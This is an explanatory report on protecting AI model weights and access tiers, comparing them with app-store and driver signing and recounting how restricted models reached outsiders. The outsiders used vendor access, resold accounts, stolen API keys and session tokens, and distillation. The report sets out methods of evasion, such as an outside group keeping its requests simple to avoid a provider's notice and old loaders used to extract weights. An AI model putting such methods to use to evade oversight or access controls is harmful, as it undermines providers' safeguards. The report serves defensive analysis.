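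Purely mathematical methods would avoid having to trust special hardware, but they are too slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it wasn't yet practical for large models. Zero-knowledge proofs can show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. If the slowdown were a thousandfold, an answer that normally takes one second would take about 17 minutes.

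### Weak points in the key release

The key server becomes an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that stores its encrypted weights and its keys with Amazon's cloud service. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the rule on who may decrypt the weights, then decrypt them without attacking the TEE. The developer could instead run its own key server, but a secure one is difficult to build. It could also keep the key server inside a TEE, which a RAND report on protecting weights effectively requires for the models that would be most dangerous if stolen. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest considering a key server that stays offline except when a model has to start.

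Old versions of the loader are another danger. If Heron finds a flaw in version 1 and releases version 2, the key server has to stop accepting version 1. Otherwise the bank, or somebody who has broken into its network, can start version 1 and use the flaw to extract the weights. Unlike a signature, a key server can block an old loader, but only if Heron updates the server's rules.

Heron can cut off the bank in the same way, though not immediately. A loader that already has the key can continue until it restarts. In NVIDIA's design the key server is also on the customer's premises, so Heron would have to deliver its new rule there. Heron could write the loader to stop unless it received new permission every day, but a machine with no network connection couldn't receive it.

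The bank has its own reason to worry about the loader, which handles all of its requests. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program secretly sends the bank's data to Heron. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to audit the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it, ideally by building the program themselves and comparing the results. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) makes a similar point about cloud companies, whose virtual machines may contain code that the customer can't inspect.

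NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less demanding. It suggests that companies usually don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code and can agree on signed files, approved hashes and network rules instead, though it accepts that some customers with sensitive data will want more. But NVIDIA warns that its design doesn't protect against a malicious system image from the model's developer, so a bank that skips the review is trusting Heron with its data.

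### Who is protected from whom

In NVIDIA's design, the bank can't read Heron's weights and Heron can't read the bank's requests. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* adds that the server's operator can run the service without being able to read either. NVIDIA explains that the developer doesn't see inputs or outputs, so Heron can't watch for misuse as it could with a hosted model. Any safeguard has to work inside the loader, and Heron's staff can't review what it flags unless the bank agrees to share reports.

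Anthropic's research design is for models that Anthropic hosts itself. It is meant to protect weights and users' data from somebody who has broken into most of the company's servers. For physical security and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, Anthropic still relied at the time on the companies that supply its computers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service meant mainly to prevent anyone else involved, including Cohere, from reading a customer's requests or the model's answers while the model is running.

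Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, also protects the user. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process alone. Apple publishes the software its servers run and enters the hash of each version in a public transparency log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks a signed statement of what a server is running, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log. The device therefore does what the key server does for Heron, except that it withholds the user's data instead of a model's key.

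The public log makes it hard for Apple to send one person's requests to a special server that records them. Apple would have to publish the spying software's hash where researchers could find it, or the device would refuse to send anything. But the log shows only which software is running, so someone still has to check that software for flaws. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes how Google is extending the system to its own cloud, using protected hardware from Intel and NVIDIA, a Google security chip and open-source software on the host machines.

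| Design | What it protects | From whom | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's design for customers' servers | Weights | The customer and the server's operator | The loader, the key server and the hardware |
| The same | Requests and answers | The model's developer and the server's operator | The loader, the hardware and the customer's own applications |
| Anthropic's research design | Weights and users' data | Intruders on most of Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's loader and key server, and its computer suppliers |
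| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Requests and answers | The cloud company, the model's developer and Cohere | The software inside the TEE and the hardware |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' data | Apple, and Google when it supplies the servers | The published software and the hardware |

This kind of privacy can conflict with oversight. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a provider using such a system couldn't hand over users' requests even under a subpoena. By the same reasoning, its staff couldn't read those requests to investigate an attack.

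### Closed models on customers' premises

Companies have started to sell this. In April 2026, Google Cloud announced a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models on NVIDIA hardware in customers' data centres. In May, NVIDIA described the protected version on Dell servers and announced that SpaceXAI would offer its models the same way. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company that also sells the system, called it "full blown Gemini". But Google announced only Flash, its faster and cheaper line, and Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* also identifies the model on the Dell servers as Gemini 3 Flash. So Google may not have put its most capable model on hardware that customers control.

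Cirrascale's chief executive told VentureBeat that the Gemini model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off, and that tampering shuts the machine down and marks it so that it has to go back to a supplier. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) concluded that even someone with physical possession of the machine couldn't get the model. NVIDIA doesn't claim this much, since its threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). Researchers have shown that physical attacks can defeat this kind of hardware protection, and Intel and AMD have responded that their products aren't meant to stop such attacks.

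Outsiders also have trouble checking the hardware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified (2025)* attributes this to a lack of public specifications, NVIDIA's proprietary technology and the design's complexity. The researchers had to piece together how the system works from scattered sources.

A bank has a contract to honour and little to gain from stealing the weights, so these limits matter less for it than for a government or criminal group that could take the machine apart in private. A developer that ships an encrypted model therefore still has to vet the customer. For the models that would be most dangerous if stolen, RAND recommends TEEs with protection against physical attacks, which NVIDIA doesn't promise for its design.

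### What a gate can buy when open models are close behind

None of these protections affect what other developers publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about 4 months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The second estimate is more relevant to access tiers for security work, but it covers only two models. If both gaps hold, an attacker turned away by OpenAI or Anthropic can expect to download a similar model within a year, and nobody will be able to monitor its use or withdraw it.

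Restricting access to a closed model can still give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in early April. If open-weight models took 4 to 7 months to match it, attackers would have had an equivalent between early August and early November. That range is an average, so it can't establish when open-weight models would match Mythos in particular, which may have been further ahead than usual. Still, Anthropic relaxed its own restrictions on a similar schedule, in September, when it let the public use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities.

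The value of a head start depends on how quickly people use it. Suppose a software company takes two months to repair a flaw that a gated model found, and a hospital takes another three months to install the repair. A four-month head start would leave attackers a month to exploit the flaw before the hospital was safe, while a seven-month head start would let the hospital finish two months early. Slow repairs in open-source software suggest that many organisations are closer to the first case.

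Developers can renew defenders' head start with each new model if they stay ahead of open-weight models and keep giving defenders access first. Meanwhile, restricting an older model becomes less useful. Once a free model can write the same exploit, refusing a freelance penetration tester no longer keeps the exploit from attackers willing to run that model themselves. The restriction still hinders the tester as much as before, so developers have good reason to review each tier's limits as open-weight models improve.

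## What do app stores and signed drivers show about review before release?

Apple, Google and Microsoft were deciding which software could run on other people's devices long before AI developers began vetting users. Like access tiers, their systems rely on proof of identity and on permissions tied to an account. Unlike tiers, they also let the company examine a finished program before anyone uses it. Attackers have still got past these checks by stealing keys, posing as honest companies and changing apps after approval.

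### What each company checks

An iPhone normally runs only code signed with a certificate that Apple issued. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company verifies the real-world identity of each developer, whether a person or a business, before issuing a certificate. The developer then submits the signed app, and any later updates, to App Review, where Apple's staff and software check that it generally works as described and has no obvious bugs or other notable problems.

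The Mac has a lighter system for apps distributed outside the App Store. The developer signs the app, and someone submits a copy to Apple for notarisation, an automated scan for malware. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket that Macs check for by default. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* claims only that Apple had a copy to check and that "no known malware was found". New malware can therefore pass, and nobody at Apple judges whether the app does what its developer says.

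Microsoft concentrates its review on drivers, the programs that let Windows use hardware such as printers and graphics cards. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a malicious one can switch off security software. Windows drivers require an extended validation (EV) certificate, which a certificate authority issues after stricter checks on the publisher (Kozák et al., *Issued for Abuse*, 2018). Microsoft's 2016 rules also require publishers to send it new kernel drivers, and it adds its own signature after a malware scan or after receiving the publisher's test results.

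Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app in its Play store, using software and human reviewers, and keeps checking apps after publication. But Android has always let people install apps from elsewhere, and Google has now added an identity check for those apps too.

| System | What the check covers | Who carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone App Store | Developer's identity, the app's behaviour, signature and permissions | Apple, then the phone | Before a certificate, before each release and when the app runs |
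| Mac apps from outside the App Store | Developer's signature and known malware | Apple's scanner, then the Mac | Before distribution and when the user opens the app |
| Windows kernel drivers | Publisher's identity, and a malware scan or test results | A certificate authority, Microsoft, then Windows | Before Microsoft signs and when Windows loads the driver |
| Google Play | Developer's identity and the app's safety | Google | Before publication and repeatedly afterwards |
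| Android developer verification | Developer's identity and registration of the app | Google, then the phone | Before a normal installation |

### Permissions inside the signature

Apple's review decides whether an app may enter the store, while entitlements limit what it can do on the device. According to Apple's *Entitlements*, an app carries them inside its code signature. For example, the operating system lets an app control the lights in someone's house only if the app has the HomeKit entitlement and the user's explicit consent.

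An attacker can't add an entitlement (a permission) to a signed app, because the signature would no longer match and an iPhone would refuse to run it. The developer can't claim every entitlement before signing either, because the final list also depends on the developer's account, and Apple reserves some entitlements for approved accounts.

The permissions can be much narrower than an AI access tier, which typically covers a whole field of work such as penetration testing. One permission lets a business app use the main cameras on Apple's Vision Pro headset, another only lets it scan barcodes, and a third lets an app send requests to the Private Cloud Compute servers.

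### Android's new identity check

Google's developer verification took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It currently covers seven participating stores, including Google Play and those run by Samsung and Xiaomi. *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend it to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and expanding over several months to every source of apps. UA.News' *Google to begin verifying Android app developers worldwide in January 2027*, relaying Ars Technica, says Google expects the system to be fully working by 1 March.

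Developers have to verify their identity with Google and register their apps. Google doesn't review the apps as part of this process, according to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* (2026). A verified developer can still distribute malware, but Google will know whose name is on the account and can make it harder for that person to start again under another name.

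In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) justified the check with Google's finding that sources outside Play had over 90 times more malware than Play did. This difference doesn't show how much identity checks would help, because Play also reviews apps, and people who want to distribute malware have an obvious reason to avoid Play. A better test would compare the change in malware in the four countries after September with the change in similar countries where the rule hadn't started.

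Owners can still install unregistered apps with a developer tool on a connected computer, or through what Google calls the advanced flow. Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline* describes the steps in the advanced flow. The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, logs in again and waits a day. They then use a fingerprint, face scan or PIN to allow unregistered apps, either for seven days or indefinitely.

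The restart is meant to cut off a scammer who is on a call with the victim or controlling the phone remotely, and the wait gives the victim time to think. Neither would do much to stop someone who has decided to install a dangerous app. That is reasonable for Android, where the main concern is scammers tricking owners.

### Stolen keys and false names

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is the best-known case of malware with genuine signatures. Its drivers were signed with private keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, and Windows accepted them. The identity checks had worked, since both companies were real businesses with legitimate certificates, but the signatures couldn't show that someone else was using the keys.

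*Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, examined how common such abuse was among ordinary criminals. It started with antivirus reports from Symantec, whose customers had agreed to share data from 10.9 million computers. The reports included 1,053,114 digitally signed files, about one in 67 of the total.

Most of these weren't the kind of malware the researchers wanted to study. They removed adware and other unwanted programs, whose publishers often obtain certificates in their own names, and looked up the remaining files on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 products flagged it and no more than a tenth of the labels suggested a merely unwanted program. That left 325 files. Because the threshold was strict, this is a count of obvious cases, not an estimate of the total. Lowering the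 threshold to 10 products gave 587 files, and lowering it to five gave 1,136.

Of the 325 files, 189 had proper signatures, and 109 of those signatures were still valid at the time of the study. The other 136 files had malformed signatures. In 101 of these, the signature didn't match the file, most likely because somebody had copied it from another program. Copying a signature needs no key and shouldn't fool anybody, but when the researchers tried it on known malware, it affected 34 antivirus products, some of which no longer detected the malware. These products seem to have counted a signature in a file's favour without properly checking it.

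The researchers then grouped programs by certificate to work out how criminals had obtained the proper signatures. If a certificate had signed both harmless programs and malware, they assumed it had been stolen from an honest publisher or misused on the publisher's own computers. If it had signed only malware, they looked for the named company in business directories. A real company at the same address suggested that an impostor had used its name. If they found no such company, they suspected that someone had set up a shell company to get the certificate.

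This method found 72 certificates that were probably compromised and 27 that certificate authorities had issued to impostors. It can confuse the two. A stolen certificate looks fraudulent if the data includes none of the owner's honest programs, and a criminal who signs a few harmless programs to build a reputation looks like a victim of theft. Still, the researchers confirmed the abuse with eight publishers, five of which hadn't known about it.

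Criminals can also get malware signed without stealing the signing key. One type of malware in the study infected software developers' computers and added its code to programs before the developers signed them. It could spread from 180 such computers to 93,016 others, about 517 for each developer.

Publishers were unlikely to discover the abuse themselves. Kozák and colleagues point out that Windows code signing had no official list of legitimate publishers, and that nobody could scan networks to find compromised certificates systematically, as researchers can for websites. A transparency log like Sigstore's would have made some of this abuse easier to find.

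### Why revocation often came too late

A certificate authority can revoke a stolen certificate, but it has to choose a date from which the revocation applies. Like models signed through Sigstore, Windows programs can carry a timestamp that keeps their signatures valid after the certificate expires. Signatures timestamped before the revocation date also stay valid. If a thief starts signing malware with a stolen certificate on 1 March and the authority revokes the certificate as of 1 June, malware timestamped between those dates still passes the check.

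Moving the date back to 1 January would catch all the malware, but it would also invalidate every legitimate program the publisher had signed. The authority could choose 1 March only if it knew when the theft happened, and often it doesn't. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that wrong revocation dates had left signed malware valid after revocation, and that some computers kept trusting revoked certificates because they never received the revocation information.

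According to slides for *The Broken Shield*, two-thirds of the compromised certificates in the earlier study had not been revoked. *Certified Malware* estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after criminals first used them to sign malware.

### When the gatekeeper approves or misses the abuse

Requiring Microsoft's own signature on drivers made a stolen certificate less useful, so attackers tried to get Microsoft to sign their drivers. In June 2021, Microsoft confirmed that it had signed malicious drivers submitted to its certification programme, including one known as Netfilter that was aimed at gamers in China. In December 2022, Microsoft said in a security advisory that several developer accounts had obtained its signature for malicious drivers, which attackers then used on computers where they already had administrator rights. The company suspended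 the accounts and blocked the drivers.

These cases are worse than Stuxnet in one respect. Stuxnet relied on keys that publishers had failed to protect, whereas Microsoft received the malicious drivers and signed them itself. The requirement still had some value, because Microsoft could identify the accounts and look for other drivers they had submitted. But it could do this only after outside security companies reported the abuse in 2022.

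Facebook got around Apple's review with a certificate that Apple had properly issued to it. Apple lets eligible organisations distribute in-house apps to their employees outside the App Store. In January 2019, TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used this arrangement to distribute a research app to the public that could monitor most of what a phone sent over the internet. Facebook paid participants, including teenagers, up to $20 a month.

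Apple revoked the certificate the day after the report and said Facebook had broken its agreement by distributing the app to consumers. The revocation also disabled the in-house apps that Facebook's employees used, because Facebook had signed them with the same certificate. Apple restored the company's access about a day later.

Apple knew the app came from Facebook, but the limit on who could install it depended largely on Facebook's promise, and that limit failed. According to Apple's guide, an iPhone must get confirmation from Apple the first time it opens an in-house app. That check establishes whether Apple still allows the app to run, but it can't distinguish an employee from a teenager whom Facebook has paid to install it. AI developers take a similar risk when they accept a red team's word that the owner of each target has agreed to the test.

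Developers can also change an app after it passes review. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle or calculator app whose developer later alters it to commit financial fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for such changes in 2025. Developers don't always need to release a new version to make these changes, since much of what an app displays may come from their own servers.

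### What the companies report

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2,093,244 (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Most of the rejected submissions weren't dangerous. Apple recorded 1,354,418 rejections under its performance guidelines, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, and 151,159 under its safety guidelines, equivalent to about 7% of rejected submissions. The safety figure excludes some serious problems that Apple files elsewhere, including privacy violations. Apple approved about 387,000 submissions after an earlier rejection, so a good part of App Review's work is getting developers to fix their apps.

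Apple also closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud, compared with 146,747 in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) for the earlier figure. Developers appealed 10,127 of the 2025 closures, and Apple restored 499 accounts, about 5% of those appealed. Apple says the number is low because most of the closed accounts were fraudulent. That may well be right, but Apple also decides the appeals, and the figure leaves out honest developers who didn't appeal.

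Google blocked more than 1.75 million policy-breaking apps from its Play store in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023 and 2.36 million in 2024, according to heise online's *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025*. Google attributes the drop to better prevention, but it could equally mean that Google's checks missed more bad apps.

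Apple and Google report these numbers themselves, and they count different things. Apple counts submissions, so an app rejected several times is counted each time, while Google counts apps. According to MacRumors, Apple releases its annual report because it agreed to in a 2021 settlement of a class action by developers. Neither company estimates how many harmful apps are still in its store. If AI developers published only how many applicants they had rejected, readers would likewise not know how many harmful applicants had been accepted.

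### Power over competitors

A company that decides which software may run can use that power against its rivals. Apple competes with many of the developers whose apps it reviews, and it takes a commission on many of their sales. For years, most of them had no practical way to put an app on an iPhone except through Apple's App Store. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over this in 2020.

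Apple replied that central control protected users. Craig Federighi, its head of software, testified in *Epic Games v. Apple* in 2021 that the Mac, where people can install software from anywhere, had a level of malware that Apple didn't find acceptable. The trial court rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims, and an appeals court upheld that result in 2023. It accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple's restrictions and held that Epic had not proved that a less restrictive system would work as well. But both courts held that Apple broke California law by stopping developers from telling users about other ways to pay.

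The European Union accepts security as a reason to check apps, but not as a reason to have only one app store. Article 6(4) of its Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to allow other app stores, though it lets them take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the device and its operating system.

Apple still controls much of how this competition works. Its *Entitlements* lists one permission for apps that serve as rival stores and others for browsers that use their own engine instead of Apple's. Competing products will not run without these entitlements. Apple can therefore set conditions for its competitors through the same mechanism that stops a game from reading someone's health records.

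EU rules also require platforms to handle complaints from businesses and publish the results. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints about restricted apps and closed accounts between July 2024 and July 2025. Apple took just under four days on average to process them. The number may be low because few developers had grievances, because they used Apple's ordinary appeals instead, which drew thousands of cases, or because they didn't expect Apple to uphold complaints about its own decisions.

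Android verification has revived the dispute because Google now checks developers whose apps are in competing stores. The Hacker News (2026) reported that phones in the first four countries would block normal installation of apps from unregistered developers, even those from Samsung's or Xiaomi's store. The rule applies to certified devices, which make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps. In December 2023, a US jury found that Google unlawfully maintained a monopoly over Android app distribution, so developers have some reason to be wary of giving it another central role.

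Google describes the change as an industry-wide effort, stresses that developers can still choose where to distribute their apps, and says registration takes less than ten minutes. Full verification costs $25 and requires government identification, but students and hobbyists can use a free account without an ID check if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices. These requirements are a small burden for a small company but a larger one for a volunteer who maintains a popular free app. The ID requirement could also deter someone with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as the author of a tool for avoiding censorship.

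Pogorelec reports that, according to Google, registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide. Play supplies a large share of those installations, so the figure shows little about small stores. Google (2026) claimed in June to have covered nearly all installations from Play but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere. Counting installations also gives little weight to apps with few users, which are the most likely to come from small developers.

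### What carries over to AI models

Accountable identity is useful for AI models for the same reasons as for apps. But *Certified Malware* found more than twice as many compromised certificates as ones issued to impostors. If access to AI models follows a similar pattern, stricter checks on applicants will do less good than protecting the accounts of approved users. The comparison is rough, because thieves could use a signing key for years without the owner noticing, but it supports the AI developers' recent insistence on hardware keys and short-lived credentials.

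Revocation should work better for hosted models than it did for Windows software, because the provider can refuse the next request without notifying millions of computers or backdating the revocation. But discovering the abuse may be just as hard. Journalists exposed Facebook's app, security companies reported the malicious drivers, and most of the publishers that confirmed a compromised certificate learned of it from researchers. A provider that relies only on its own monitoring would miss cases like these, so it also needs a way for outsiders to report suspicious use and should be ready to act on what they report.

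In the Facebook case, one revocation also disabled the company's internal apps, which is another reason to keep access tiers in separate workspaces. If a bank separates them, its AI provider can suspend the penetration testers without cutting off the malware analysts during an attack.

As Apple does with entitlements, a provider could make permissions narrower where software can recognise the boundary. For example, it could let a model read a customer's code but not run it, or connect to only one test network. For some permissions, Apple requires the user's consent as well as its own approval. That is easy on a phone, because the person whose data is at stake is usually the one using it and can refuse when prompted. The owner of a server that a penetration tester wants to attack would not see a similar prompt.

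Both app stores keep checking after approval, and models need this more than apps do. An app is a particular set of files, so Apple can compare a suspicious version with the one it approved. Apps usually stay as approved, and Apple's 59,000 altered apps were exceptions. Normal use of a model involves new requests, so an approved user can ask for malware analysis one day and an attack tool the next without changing any software.

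### Where the comparison breaks down

An operating system can deny an app access to the camera because the camera is a defined resource. Apps can reach it only through the operating system, which can refuse access regardless of the app's purpose. "Defensive use" isn't a resource that can be controlled this way, because a defender and an attacker may need the same exploit code.

Entitlements on phones don't control how an app uses its access either. Once a user lets a receipt scanner use the camera, the app could also photograph the papers next to the receipt. The operating system enforces access to the camera, but Apple has to rely on review, complaints and the threat of removal to control what the app does with the pictures. An AI provider that approves penetration testing has even less control over how the permission is used, because it extends to many tasks and the resulting code can leave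 the provider's servers.

Android's bypass is also a poor model for access to dangerous capabilities. Google can let experienced owners install unregistered apps because much of the risk falls on their own phones and data. Someone who asks for ransomware can't accept the risk on behalf of the hospital it might hit. A day's wait would also hardly discourage a criminal who had spent weeks planning. The 50-device limit for hobbyists is a poor model too, because it reduces the damage an app can do by limiting how many people can install it, while a single answer from a model may be enough for an attack.

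Review before release also depends on knowing what a product is for. Apple rejected more than 22,000 submissions in 2025 for hidden or undocumented features. If a reviewer finds a casino inside an app described as a calculator, the mismatch is evidence of deceit. A general model has no comparable description, since writing a wedding speech and finding a flaw in a web server are both ordinary uses of it. Before release, testers can measure what the model can do, but the results won't show which abilities a particular customer will use.

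An application for an access tier gives the provider some of the missing information about purpose, because the customer has to describe the intended work. Suppose a hospital says it wants help analysing malware found on its own computers, then asks how to disable the controllers in a power station. The provider can investigate because the request doesn't match the application, much as an app reviewer could if a calculator app contained a casino. The same question from a penetration testing firm would look normal, even if the firm's client had no connection to the power station.

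## How have restricted models reached people who were not admitted?

Outsiders have reached AI models using stolen keys and false names, the same methods attackers used to get past software signing. People with legitimate access have also helped them, which is how a small group reportedly came to use Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Most of the other known cases involve ordinary accounts, so they are better evidence of how outsiders get access than of how often they get into the vetted tiers.

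### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says that one person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating the day after Bloomberg's report. Anthropic has confirmed much less than Bloomberg's source claimed.

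| Question | Bloomberg's account | Anthropic's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | Yes | It was investigating a report that they had |
| Where did they get in? | Partly through the access of a contractor's employee | The report concerned one of its vendors' environments |
| For how long? | From 7 April, and they still had access two weeks later | Not stated |
| What did they do with it? | No cyberattacks | Not stated |
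| Did they reach anything else? | Not established | No sign of a breach outside the vendor's environment |

The live demonstration is fairly good evidence that the group could use the model. The starting date and the claim that the use was harmless depend more on the group's own account.

Glasswing's vetting probably never applied to the contractor. CBS News explains that Anthropic's vendors help it develop its models, so the contractor was a supplier, not one of the partners Anthropic had chosen and vetted. The Next Web blamed the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at the vendor. A developer can therefore vet every customer and still lose control of a model through a vendor that never applied for an access tier.

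Anthropic said it was looking into a report, which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg and not from its own monitoring. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. A classifier for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic would have had a better chance of catching the group by checking who was connected.

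Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. At the time, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) relayed that it was unclear which vendor was involved, and the trade site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut off the group. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of its cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That fits the group's claim that it did no harm but can't confirm it, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable.

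### Accounts for sale

The market in ordinary AI accounts is easier to document, because the sellers advertise. Researchers at Okta, which sells login systems, have described more than half a dozen services offering illicit access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, passed its customers' requests to Claude through a pool of accounts that held free promotional credit, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. The Hacker News reported that a configuration error had revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar service, Ecomagent, had nearly 970.

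At those prices, an account with $100 of free credit brings in $5 to $15. If getting past a provider's identity check costs the reseller more than that, the account loses money. Vetting can therefore stop a lot of cheap resale even if a determined criminal could still pass the check. It would do less to stop the resale of a vetted tier, because a customer who wants help with an attack would presumably pay more than one who wants cheap coding help.

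Other resellers serve people whom the developers exclude by country. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, Lawfare, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, although the developers ban the use of both in China. The sellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* (IBTimes UK) reports that some resellers divide one subscription among dozens of customers. It also reports that some researchers and developers argue Anthropic's tighter identity checks helped create this market, because people who can't pass them turn to resellers.

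Bans alone don't seem to put the sellers out of business. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. A seller can easily keep that promise when a new account takes minutes to open. In a vetted tier, each replacement would require another identity and another review, so a ban should be harder for the seller to recover from.

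None of these sources shows anyone reselling access to a vetted cyber tier. Poison Claude and Ecomagent advertised Opus, Sonnet and an OpenAI coding model, but didn't claim that the models would refuse less. This absence is weak evidence that such resale doesn't happen, because a seller with a Daybreak Red account would have good reason to stay off public channels. Even an advertisement wouldn't prove much, since Okta warned that resellers can promise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one.

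Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides the closest thing to evidence about vetted programmes. The company had strengthened verification for security research programmes, educational accounts and startups, which it described as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't specify which security programmes, or whether any fraudulent accounts had looser safeguards.

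### Stolen keys and sessions

Some sellers avoid paying for accounts by using stolen access that a company pays for. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, call this LLMjacking. In cases Mandiant handled in 2026, some victims' bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026).

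A resale service called Jet Night offered unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month. One criminal supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The keys were valid, so the check on each request accepted them, as designed. Jet Night also announced several outages, which probably happened because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

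When someone steals access to a model, the account holder has the best reason to notice, because they get the bill. But bills are a poor way to detect the misuse that access tiers are supposed to prevent. A thief who wants one working exploit might make 50 requests in an afternoon, too few for anyone to notice on an invoice.

According to Anthropic's September report, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole customers' API keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. That key gave them access only to the ordinary models.

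A key with a vetted tier's permissions would probably sell well. Criminals pay little for a personal AI account but considerably more for a company's, according to a Google adviser cited in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026.

Thieves also steal session tokens, which websites store in the browser after login so that users don't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who holds a valid token can take over the session without a password or a second login step (Chavanne, 2026, *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*). Okta studied a file of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and posted on Telegram on 2 August. It contained 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of which had not yet expired (ID.nl, 2026, *AI-account gehackt via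 sessietokens*). The criminals gave the file away to advertise a paid subscription, so it is only a sample of what they steal.

Customers can also lose keys they have entrusted to another company. On 16 October, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores its users' keys for several AI providers. Some users found unauthorized charges of more than $1,000. OpenCode warned users the next day and told them to replace their keys, but had not disclosed how the attackers got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). A bank with well-guarded systems would still have been exposed if one of its developers had saved a key there.

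### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

OpenCode called the attack on its users a large-scale attempt at distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. If a competitor distils a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but the competitor's model gains some of the closed model's abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns, bringing the number of companies it had accused to seven.

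| Company | Exchanges counted in February | Exchanges counted in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
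| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

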